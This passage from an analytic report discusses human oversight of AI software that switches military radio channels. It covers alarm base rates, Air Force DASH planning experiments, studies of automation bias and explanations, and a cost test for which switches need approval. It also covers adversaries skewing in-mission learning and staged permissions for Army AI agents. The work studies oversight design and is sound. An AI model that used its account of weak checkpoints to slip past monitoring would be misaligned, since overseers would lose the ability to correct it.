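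Telling crews to distrust their displays would not have been safe either. Kahn and colleagues say that when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### What an alarm is worth when jamming is rare

Patriot crews also had few enemy missiles to find. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that US and allied forces quickly won control of the air, which drastically changed what was in the sky. When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the system is accurate, and this also applies to jamming detectors.

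Suppose a detector flags 99% of the checks in which there is jamming and wrongly flags 1% of the checks in which there is none. Jamming is present in one check out of 1,000. Over 100,000 checks, there is jamming in 100, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean checks. Of its 1,098 alarms, only 99 are right, which is 9%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

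Here *h* is the share of real jamming that the detector flags, *f* is the share of clean checks that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the share of all checks with jamming present. The value of *b* depends on the enemy, and the vendor can't know it. The table shows how the answer changes with *b* for two detectors that both flag 99% of real jamming.

| Checks with jamming | Alarms that are right, 1% false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
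|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |

An officer who investigates every alarm from the first detector on a quiet front finds nothing ten times out of eleven. If the detector checks every half second, as JamShield did, it produces about 72 false alarms an hour, which take 36 minutes to investigate at 30 seconds each. The officer will soon learn to ignore the alarms, and will be right 91% of the time. An officer who acted on alarms only as often as they proved right would ignore nine out of ten real attacks. The detector misses only one real case in nearly 99,000 quiet checks, so the officer can also learn to trust it completely when it raises no alarm.

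People also lose trust in automated aids more easily than they regain it. In experiments, a failure affected their behaviour more than a run of good results. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA trials who was convinced that an AI assistant would endanger the aircraft and switched it off before it could help.

Training can teach the wrong level of trust. At an exercise where the opposing force jams constantly, one check in ten might involve real jamming, and the detector's alarms would then be right 92% of the time. If a soldier learned there to act on every alarm, most of their switches on a quiet front would be needless. Requiring several bad readings in a row, as Barajas and colleagues did, would help somewhat. The display could also show how many of the last 20 alarms in the area proved right, which operators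 could use without knowing the formula.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The largest recent body of evidence on military operators working with AI recommendations comes from a US Air Force series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and Air Force coders build tools over about two weeks, and military staff use them in a simulated battle at a laboratory in Las Vegas. The tasks were battle planning, which gives a person minutes to choose among many options, whereas the example unit's officer has seconds to choose among a few in radio switching. The experiments are still useful because participants had to judge machine recommendations under pressure and make the final decision themselves.

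DASH 1, in April 2025, covered which actions were possible against a given target or unit. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, US and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster, tripled the number of valid solutions, and made errors at about the same rate as people. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the AI run came second.

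The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment in July 2025 focused on choosing the best weapon to destroy an identified target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one company's output.

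The tools ranked their solutions, so operators could concentrate on the top of each list. Reviewing the first five solutions for each of 20 problems in an hour would leave 36 seconds per solution. That is manageable, but operators would not see a good option ranked 40th, so the ranking would largely determine what they chose.

According to the official account, software errors were comparable with human errors, and one correction to a single company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds and people produced three in about 16 minutes,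 but that not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as proposing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

The plan would look sound to anyone who did not check the forecast, just as a move to C-band looks sound to anyone who does not check the hill. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the operators, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). DefenseScoop reports a sixteen-fold speed-up for DASH 2, while Gen. Claude's times imply 120-fold.

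In DASH 3, in autumn 2025, people and machines made complete plans, including supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The best machine took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable.

The comparison favours the machine in several ways. Col. Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that it deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text so that its software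 could use them. The 97% figure is for the best tool only, and Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The simulation did not fully model weather, which had led the machines to make mistakes in DASH 2. Staff introduced the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so it is unclear whether the software had stopped making such mistakes.

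The published results compare plans made by people with plans made by machines. They don't give the share of faulty machine plans that operators caught, which is the figure that matters most for oversight. Some arithmetic suggests that catching them would be a demanding task. If the software's plans are valid 97% of the time and the operator's replacements are valid 48% of the time, rejecting a faulty plan gains an average of 0.48 valid plans, and rejecting a sound one loses 0.52. Even an operator who caught every faulty plan would end up with fewer valid plans than one who accepted everything if they also rejected more than about one sound plan in 35.

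Rejecting a sound plan does much less harm if the operator can take the software's second choice instead. If that choice is also valid 97% of the time, the switch lowers the chance of using a valid plan by only 3 percentage points, so the operator can reasonably reject anything that looks odd. But two plans from the same software may share a fault, and switching to the second would then gain nothing.

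In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which linked three steps into one process: identifying possible actions, matching weapons to them, and building the plan. Each simulation used a different team's tool for each step. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an operator whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

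Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the finished plan is right only 73% of the time. The operator may see only the finished plan, with no sign of which step failed. An automated switch involves a similar chain of steps. In a later DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the Air Force measured each run in real time. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no error rates.

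Participants' trust grew. A lieutenant in DASH 3 who began as a sceptic told the Air Force that seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions" increased trust in the system. That reaction is sensible when a tool gives planners a first draft, but it would be worrying in a signal officer who has 20 seconds to approve a finished switch and no time to correct the other 20%.

Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, has suggested starting with narrow uses in which operators already have a fairly good sense of what the result should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Radio switching fits this description fairly well, because the example unit has only a few options to switch to and an experienced signal officer will often prefer one before the software makes a recommendation.

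### What the display should show

A recommendation to switch could come with five kinds of information. The table shows an invented display for the example unit and the mistake each line could help the officer notice.

| Information | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Jamming across all of S-band | A hill or a broken cable that the software took for jamming |
| Evidence | High energy on four of five S-band channels, measured by six radios in the last 3 seconds | Old readings, or readings from one badly placed radio |
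| Confidence | 17 of the last 20 alarms like this were right | A percentage that nobody has checked against results |
| Alternatives | Stay, or send calls for fire over HF and wait | A better option that the software ranked lower |
| Effect on others | Two radios have not acknowledged, and a neighbouring unit uses part of the channel | Stranded radios or interference with a friendly unit |

All of this has to fit on a screen the officer can read in a few seconds, so a designer might show one line and let the officer open the rest. Even a clear display may not improve the officer's judgement, because experiments on explanations have had discouraging results.

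*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which improved overall results. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. When software is usually right, explanations would therefore help operators accept more good switches, but they would not help operators catch the rare bad switch that the approval step is supposed to stop. When the experiment split the advice by type of input, people overrode wrong advice less often, so breaking the evidence into separate lines, as in the table, could backfire.

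Explanations are better at raising confidence than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the same stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every answer. In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that these made operators more confident in their decisions. Given the laboratory results, that confidence is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

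Operators can also read an explanation instead of checking the recommendation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people reviewing AI recommendations for nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations, but looked at them instead of the shift plan and accepted recommendations about as often as before. A signal officer might likewise read a sentence about jamming instead of looking at the map, and miss that all the silent radios are in one valley, which might mean that terrain is the cause.

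More careful design has not solved this yet. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing an AI agent's work missed small but important errors in the long list of steps it had taken. They then built an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added speed could still help when operators have only 20 seconds. Writing explanations to persuade seems to be a mistake. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI. About the same share did so with neutral explanations, and a smaller share did so with persuasive ones.

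Explanations seem to help when they show where the person's reasoning differs from the machine's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier research, and contrasts such explanations with long, fluent ones that raise confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong. To show the difference, the software needs the officer's own judgment, so it could ask the officer to tap a likely cause, such as jamming, terrain or a broken radio, before it displays its own. The cadets at West Point also committed to an answer first. Asking first takes a few seconds, so it suits the return to S-band better than the first move away from it. Officers would also need training, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

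When there is no time to ask, the software could show the strongest evidence against its recommendation at the top of the screen. In the valley example, it would show "All three silent radios are behind the same hill", and the officer would know to check the map before moving the other 37 radios.

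## Deciding which switches need a person's approval

A better display may help an officer catch more bad recommendations, but the officer still has to read the good ones, and the unit has to wait for each review. Approval is worth requiring only where the errors it stops would do more harm than the delays and mistaken refusals it causes.

### A test for requiring approval

Suppose a share *p* of the software's recommendations is wrong, and each wrong switch causes a loss *L*. If the software acts alone, the average loss is *pL* per recommendation. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the wrong switches reduces that loss by *pcL*.

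Reviewing has two costs. Every recommendation waits for the officer, and that delay costs *D*. The officer also rejects a share *r* of the good recommendations, and each refusal causes a loss *M* because the unit stays on a failing link. Good recommendations make up 1 − p of the total, so approval pays when:

pcL > D + (1 − p)rM

In an example with invented figures, the software is wrong 3% of the time, the officer catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of good recommendations, the delay does 1 unit of harm, and a mistaken refusal does 10. If a wrong switch does L units of harm, approval prevents an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × L, or 0.015L, per recommendation. It causes an average of 1 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 10, or 1.485. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong switch does more than about 99 times as much harm as the delay.

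Any measure of loss will work if every term uses it. In the example unit, a 30-second review of a switch away from a jammed band keeps 40 radios out of contact, a loss of 1,200 radio-seconds. If that is D, then M is 12,000 radio-seconds when a mistaken refusal leaves the unit jammed for five minutes. Approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong switch lost at least about 119,000 radio-seconds, or 50 minutes without contact for the whole unit. By the earlier count, a needless move to C-band and back loses 1,040 radio-seconds.

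The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Approval pays when L exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| The software is wrong 10% of the time | 29 |
| The software is wrong 0.3% of the time | 999 |
| The officer catches 90% of errors | 55 |
| The officer catches 10% of errors | 495 |
| A queue makes the average delay four times as long | 299 |

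Approval also requires an officer who can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If the officer rejects both equally often, c equals r, and the test becomes c × [pL − (1 − p)M] > D. This can be true only if the software's switches do more harm than good on average, in which case the unit should turn the software off.

The formula ignores the fact that waiting does no harm when the software raises a false alarm on a healthy link, because messages are still getting through. If every wrong recommendation were of this kind, the threshold in the example would fall only from 99 to 97. The correction matters more for software that is often wrong.

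### Measuring the inputs and guessing the rest

D is the easiest input to estimate because a unit can time its own reviews and moves. The unit can estimate r and M in an exercise where staff know where the jammers are and can work out afterwards which recommendations were sound.

The error rate p is harder to estimate, because a log of 200 switches contains only about six wrong ones if the rate is 3%, and the rate changes when the enemy changes tactics. The catch rate c is harder still, because a log doesn't show the errors that the officer missed. Laboratory figures offer a rough starting point, though none come from signal officers. In the experiment on written explanations, for example, people overrode about 40% of wrong AI advice.

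For an ordinary mistake, the staff can calculate L by counting radios and seconds. For a rare and severe one, such as artillery fire on a patrol whose radio gave it away, they have to guess, but they only need to judge whether L is above or below the threshold. The loss from a needless channel change is plainly less than 99 times the loss from the delay, and the loss from exposing a hidden patrol is plainly more. Better numbers are worth collecting only for switches near the threshold. Because the test compares averages, a commander who especially wants to avoid a rare disaster should set L higher than the average loss.

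### An authority for each kind of switch

Whose radios a switch affects matters more than how many. If the example unit had 400 radios instead of 40, the harm from waiting and the harm from a wrong switch would both be ten times as large, so the comparison would come out the same. A neighbouring unit that suffers interference adds only to L, because it gains nothing from a fast switch.

Reversibility limits L in the other direction. If a unit can return to its old settings within seconds, it loses only seconds to a wrong switch. But some effects remain after the radios switch back, including data that another network has already received and a position that the enemy has already found.

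| Switch | What going back can undo | Who pays for a mistake | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hop | Nothing to undo, as the next hop replaces it | The unit | Pre-authorised |
| New channel from the unit's assigned list | Nearly everything, in seconds | The unit | Pre-authorised |
| Leaving a band that has failed | Most of it in seconds, but finding stranded radios takes minutes | The unit | Pre-authorised |
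| Leaving a band that is getting worse but still works | The same | The unit | Veto |
| Returning to the original band | The same | The unit | Approval |
| Moving to a commercial or allied network | The route, but not the data already sent | The unit and the network's owner and other users | Approval |
| Breaking radio silence | Nothing | The unit and anyone near the transmitter | Approval |

Frequency hops happen too fast for a person to approve, and a bad one loses a few milliseconds of speech. The argument for pre-authorising a switch to a channel on the assigned list is that whoever drew up the list has already checked that the unit may use each frequency, so a mistake should harm only that unit. Switching to a channel that is not on the list should need approval because it could harm another unit while the operator's screen showed nothing wrong.

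Leaving a failed band without approval is the choice most open to dispute, because it can strand soldiers. But the lost radio time is still far too small to justify requiring approval. Even if the radio of the soldier who calls for artillery counts as much as 100 others, a needless move to C-band and back would lose the equivalent of about 2,200 radio-seconds instead of 1,040, and the threshold for requiring approval is 119,000. This calculation leaves out emissions, which could outweigh everything else for a unit that is trying to hide. That unit should treat the move like breaking radio silence.

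A veto suits a band that is getting worse gradually, because the window can open while messages still get through.

Returning to S-band is less urgent because C-band works. If one radio is beyond C-band's range, a 30-second review loses only 30 radio-seconds, and a mistaken refusal loses 120 if the software requests approval again two minutes later. The chance of error is higher, perhaps 20%, because the jammer may only have paused. A wrong return loses 1,160 radio-seconds, 1,040 for the two moves and 120 for the three seconds before the software detects the jamming. If the officer again stops half of the wrong switches and refuses 5% of the correct ones, requiring approval saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,160, or 116 radio-seconds, and loses 30 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 120, or about 35.

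The owner of a commercial or allied network can see where the traffic comes from, and the network's other users need the capacity. Allies also have their own rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard for military AI, while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility. A signal officer may have no authority to accept those risks, so the commander should approve any switch to such a network.

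Getting a person's approval may take longer than the unit can be out of contact. In that case, the commander should decide before the operation whether the software may use a particular network, and for which messages. If the commander has not agreed, the software should not have the option. The same goes for any switch that could do severe harm and leaves no time for review.

Software should also need a person's approval to break radio silence because it may mistake the silence for a fault. If it counts replies, a unit that has stopped transmitting looks much like one whose link has failed. The software might then transmit on every band to find the missing radios, which is what the commander wanted to avoid. Waiting for approval does little harm because the unit planned to be silent, and a soldier with an urgent warning can still press the transmit key.

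### The case for minimal supervision

Karen Zita Haigh, a specialist in electronic warfare and embedded AI, would leave much less to people. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) summarises a podcast in which Haigh says a cognitive system should predict the spectrum, make decisions towards a goal and learn from its own actions, all at the speed of the mission and "with minimal human supervision". Haigh's example is a drone swarm whose commander expects to lose 10% of the aircraft but can't know which ones. Nobody can plan the remaining aircraft's new assignments in advance, so the swarm has to work them out as it loses aircraft. Jamming creates a similar problem, since planners can expect to lose some channels without knowing which.

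The approval test supports Haigh's position on hops, channels and most changes of band. Learning during the mission is a problem because the software no longer matches the version the unit tested. The unit estimates p from past switches, so the estimate goes out of date as the software learns. An enemy could also influence what the software learns, for instance by briefly jamming C-band each time the unit moves there until the software stops choosing it.

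Haigh says that no system is foolproof against an adversary and that varied data is the best protection. She cites a 2017 study in which sticky notes on stop signs fooled a recognition model, and she blames the model's narrow training data. Varied data may not help against a trick that nobody thought to include. In DARPA's spectrum contest, the GatorWings team replaced its learning method with written rules because its rivals changed too quickly.

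These are good reasons to restrict what the software may learn, but weaker reasons to make an officer approve every switch, because the officer would see the same misleading readings.

Haigh also thinks bureaucracy is a bigger obstacle than technology. According to JED, she says the US has largely failed to adopt CESMO, a NATO standard that lets coalition forces share what they observe in the spectrum in real time. Software with readings from an ally on the other side of a ridge would be less likely to mistake the ridge for a jammer, so faster permission to share would leave officers fewer errors to catch.

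### The worry that people lose their grip

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human judgment weakens in stages. At first, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. Later, it ranks and filters the options, so the person chooses from a list the software has shaped. At the highest levels of automation, people influence the outcome only through design and authorisation, and responsibility is spread so widely across designers, commanders and operators that it is hard to say who caused a result.

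They also describe a feedback loop that applies to networks. Commanders may judge a system's results using data the system itself produces, so its mistakes seem to confirm its choices. This would happen if a link passed its test messages but delivered an old map.

Annett and Giordano propose matching human engagement to five levels of autonomy rather than having people approve everything. The engagement ranges from checking recommendations at the lowest level to testing and setting limits before deployment at the highest. The proposal also requires human checkpoints at set thresholds and logs that auditors can inspect. Commanders could allow more autonomy when time is short and less when the risk is high. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people disengage, and that more autonomy does not increase it by itself.

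Their essays contain no measurements, but experiments on automation bias support much of the worry. Those experiments are also the best argument against relying on checkpoints. An officer who has 20 seconds to review a recommendation, and has just seen 199 good ones in a row, may be no more engaged than one who reads a log at the end of the day. A checkpoint the officer can't use properly also makes responsibility harder to trace, because the log shows a human decision.

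In August 2026 the two and a third author published a related argument, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026). They would give machines the tasks that depend on speed and have people supervise by setting the intent and limits. They keep the decision itself with a person and reject any gain in speed that would weaken accountability for the use of force. They write about the contest over information and behaviour, and a change of radio channel is not a use of force. Applied to a radio network, their model would probably allow most of the pre-authorised actions in the table.

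### Command instead of control

Most of the international debate about supervising military AI concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that came from fears about weapons operating for long periods without a supervisor. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue for replacing control with command. They define control as direct oversight by an operator who understands what the system is doing and can intervene. Under command, a person states the mission's purpose and limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. This approach is modelled on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

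They object to control because it depends on a steady link between the person and the machine, which an enemy will try to cut, and because it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. The first objection is even stronger for radio switching than for the robots they have in mind. The software has to act because a link has failed, and a distant radio may need that same link to send the officer a request for approval. Requiring approval would then leave the radio unable to switch.

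Hepworth and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Devitt with an earlier version of the idea, which used "advance control directives". These are based on the medical practice of letting patients record beforehand which treatments they would accept, much as a pre-authorised switch is approved before it is needed.

The comparison with mission command is less convincing. A good subordinate understands the reason for an order and can tell when following it would defeat its purpose. A sergeant told to stay in contact would know not to transmit during an ambush, while software with the same goal might transmit anyway. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this. In their table, they judge that machines can't meet the principle of mutual trust, and they give a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. They rate machines as suited only to competence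 and accepting risk.

Until software can understand intent, commanders have to turn theirs into explicit limits, such as "no transmission before 0400". Setting limits is also a form of control, so much of the disagreement over command versus control comes from defining control narrowly. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defends the older term, arguing that the US Defense Department should adopt "meaningful human control", and treats "human in the loop" as appealing but simplified. For someone writing a requirement, the choice between command and control matters less than which switches the software may make without a person's approval.

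### Army Cyber Command's staged permissions

An organisation can start with tight permissions and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, described this approach in October 2026. Its AI agents work on cyber tasks in the Army's main network, so the example is a guide to the method but not to radio switching.

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people under a colonel. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), staff first train the agents and run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. They then gradually let the agents into the real network, check their work and retrain them where necessary. Lt. Gen. Eubank, the command's head, said it treats each agent like a basic-level human operator, allowed to do "only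 so much". As the agents learn, the command expands their permissions and gradually reduces the guardrails.

Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Project Griffin, a separate Army programme, is meant to go further than Army Cyber Command's current practice of keeping a person in the loop. MeriTalk reports that the project's first awards were for software that responds to intruders within limits set by a human operator, which amounts to pre-authorised action.

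The approach fits the approval test well. Suppose a wrong switch does 200 times as much harm as the delay. At an error rate of 3%, the threshold is 99, so approval is worthwhile. If a longer record shows that the rate is 1%, the threshold rises to 299, and the unit can let the software act alone. The example unit might begin by approving every switch in training, then pre-authorise channel changes, and then pre-authorise departures from a failed band.

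Eubank's comparison with a human operator has limits. A soldier who has done a job well for six months will probably do it well next month, but retraining or a software update can change an agent's behaviour overnight. A good record should therefore count only for the version of the agent that was running at the time. The record should also restart when an enemy introduces a new jammer, because the jammer changes the error rate even if the software stays the same.

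Checking becomes harder as agents speed up. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, which is about three months of human work per day. Even if checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, one day's output would take a person about nine days to check, so daily reviews at that speed can cover only a sample. Eubank said that no agent had strayed yet, but the command has not published error rates or the standard that an agent must meet before it gets wider permissions.

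### Whether the weapons directive covers communications

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US rule people cite most often in this debate, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Annett and Giordano describe it as requiring human involvement whenever the military uses AI-based systems in an engagement, which is broader than the directive's wording. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover software that only moves the example unit from S-band to C-band.

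The directive covers non-kinetic force, so it might apply to a radio that can also jam the enemy if the radio's software decides when to jam. Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment do not need the approval from senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, but the rest of the directive still applies. A data link on an armed drone is part of a weapon system, so the directive's requirements for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy and a clear display of system status would reasonably apply to it.

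Other policies do cover ordinary switching software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive repeats, apply to all the department's AI. One of them requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum does not require approval beforehand, so a pre-authorised switch could meet that definition if the operator can see it and undo it.

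The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. For a signal officer, this should mean that a vendor can't quietly update the switching software during an operation.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code, including scripts, as unverified, and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. Software that picks C-band from a list changes no code, but an AI agent that writes a new script for the network's controller probably falls under the rule. Such a script could also reach every router at once, which is a practical reason for the same review.

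### Speed and risk in Pentagon policy

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts more weight on speed. In a memo to senior leaders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pledged to make the department an "AI-first" force, focusing on warfighting, intelligence and office work (Shephard Media, *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*). In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

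In terms of the test, this claim means that D is usually larger than pcL. That is true of most channel changes but not of breaking radio silence. Hegseth was mainly discussing how fast the department develops and buys AI, and a unit that adopts software quickly can still require approval for some of the software's actions.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports another order, issued in January, that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. If vendors can't restrict how the forces use their products, the forces have to set the limits themselves.

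In October, a memo on defences against drones told officials to treat delay in approving equipment as an operational risk and to document their reasons for any refusal. The memo also backs Project Spectrum Strike, AI-driven software to authorise the government's use of radio frequencies and prevent conflicts, according to the announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the Pentagon had reissued its guidance by 10 November. Documenting refusals would be a good habit for signal officers too, because their units could use the records to estimate r.

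The safeguards meant to accompany this speed are less developed. GAO asked officials on ten AI projects about the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. KJZZ reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps units follow the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but a signal officer who receives new switching software should still not assume that someone else is monitoring it.

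Weapons policy is also moving towards less human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the weapons directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text appeared to be public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to read.

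The update could change whether the directive covers a tactical network. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, the directive might cover a network such as NGC2, which carries calls for artillery fire, even though none of its radios is a weapon.

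## Setting limits and providing override and reversal

When software may change channel or leave a failed band without approval, the signal officer can still set limits before the operation that every proposed setting must meet. After a switch, the officer can stop the software or undo its changes. Both controls need careful design, because a limit can keep a unit on a jammed channel and a badly timed stop can leave the unit split between two channels.

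### Rules that software checks before a switch

The first limits could come from the joint restricted frequency list, which US forces already keep. It names frequencies that friendly forces should avoid jamming, with the places and times that apply. Friendly forces must never deliberately jam "taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly intelligence staff are listening to, so a commander has to weigh the lost intelligence before jamming them.

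Staff write the restricted list to prevent friendly jamming, but software that switches frequencies needs it too. If the example unit moved its network onto a guarded frequency, its 40 radios could drown out the traffic that the intelligence staff wanted to hear. The software also needs the unit's own list of assigned channels, because a frequency missing from the restricted list may still belong to a neighboring brigade. The software should use only assigned channels that the restricted list doesn't bar.

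Someone then has to turn each entry into values that a computer can compare. For civilian spectrum, *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) suggests using values for the protected frequency, the interference threshold, the area, the authority behind the rule and the period in which it applies. The system also records which version of a rule it used. That record would help a signal officer explain why the unit was on a channel that headquarters had barred an hour earlier. *A Semantic Framework for Enabling Radio Spectrum Policy Management and Evaluation* (2020) describes a similar design for US government spectrum, which checks each request against stored policies and explains how it applied them.

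DARPA's neXt Generation (XG) programme aimed to let radios use idle frequencies without interfering with the frequencies' owners. The *XG Communications Program Information Briefing* (2005) describes the rules for using frequencies as files that a radio can download and an authority can revoke, applied by an engine that is separate from the rest of the radio.

*Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2007) describes how such an engine works. One part of the radio reads the sensors and proposes a transmission. A second part, the policy reasoner, checks the proposal against the rules and returns yes, no, or yes if the proposal also meets certain conditions. The radio must not transmit without a yes. Typical rules allow transmission between 5180 and 5250 MHz, forbid it between 08:00 and 10:00, or allow it within 30 miles of a given point. Denker, Elenius and colleagues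 demonstrated the reasoner on several sets of rules, including the rules a regulator set for spectrum use at a 2007 conference.

XG radios had to be able to leave a channel within 50 milliseconds, so the check had to be faster than that. With more than 50 realistic rules loaded, an ordinary laptop handled about 200 requests a second, or 5 milliseconds each on average. If the reasoner can't establish permission in the time allowed, the request is denied. A check this fast adds almost no delay to a change of channel or band. It would be too slow to run before every hop of the fastest frequency-hopping radios, but the software could check the whole set of hopping frequencies once, before the radio starts using them.

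Rules based on what a radio detects are weaker than rules based on a list. In August 2006, DARPA and its contractor drove six XG radios around an Army range in Virginia, among older military radios. Some gullies blocked signals so thoroughly that radios at the bottom could not detect others nearby. A radio there might detect no signal on a channel, pass the check, and interfere with a receiver on higher ground.

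People can also make mistakes when they translate a rule into code. Wilkins and colleagues state one sample rule in words, with a power limit of 10 milliwatts, and in their formal language, with a limit of 100. If both figures are in milliwatts, the formal version allows ten times as much power. A signal officer could catch such mistakes by testing the checker on settings with known answers, such as a transmission at 11 milliwatts, which it should refuse.

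### Five rules for the example unit

The table sets out five rules that the example unit's signal officer might write. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Harm it limits | When it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Use only assigned channels that the restricted list doesn't bar at this place and time | Interference with other units or with aircraft | The enemy is jamming every permitted channel |
| Keep each radio at or below 5 watts | Emissions that give away a position | A radio behind a hill needs more power to be heard |
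| Wait at least five minutes between band changes | Switching back and forth | C-band turns out to be jammed too |
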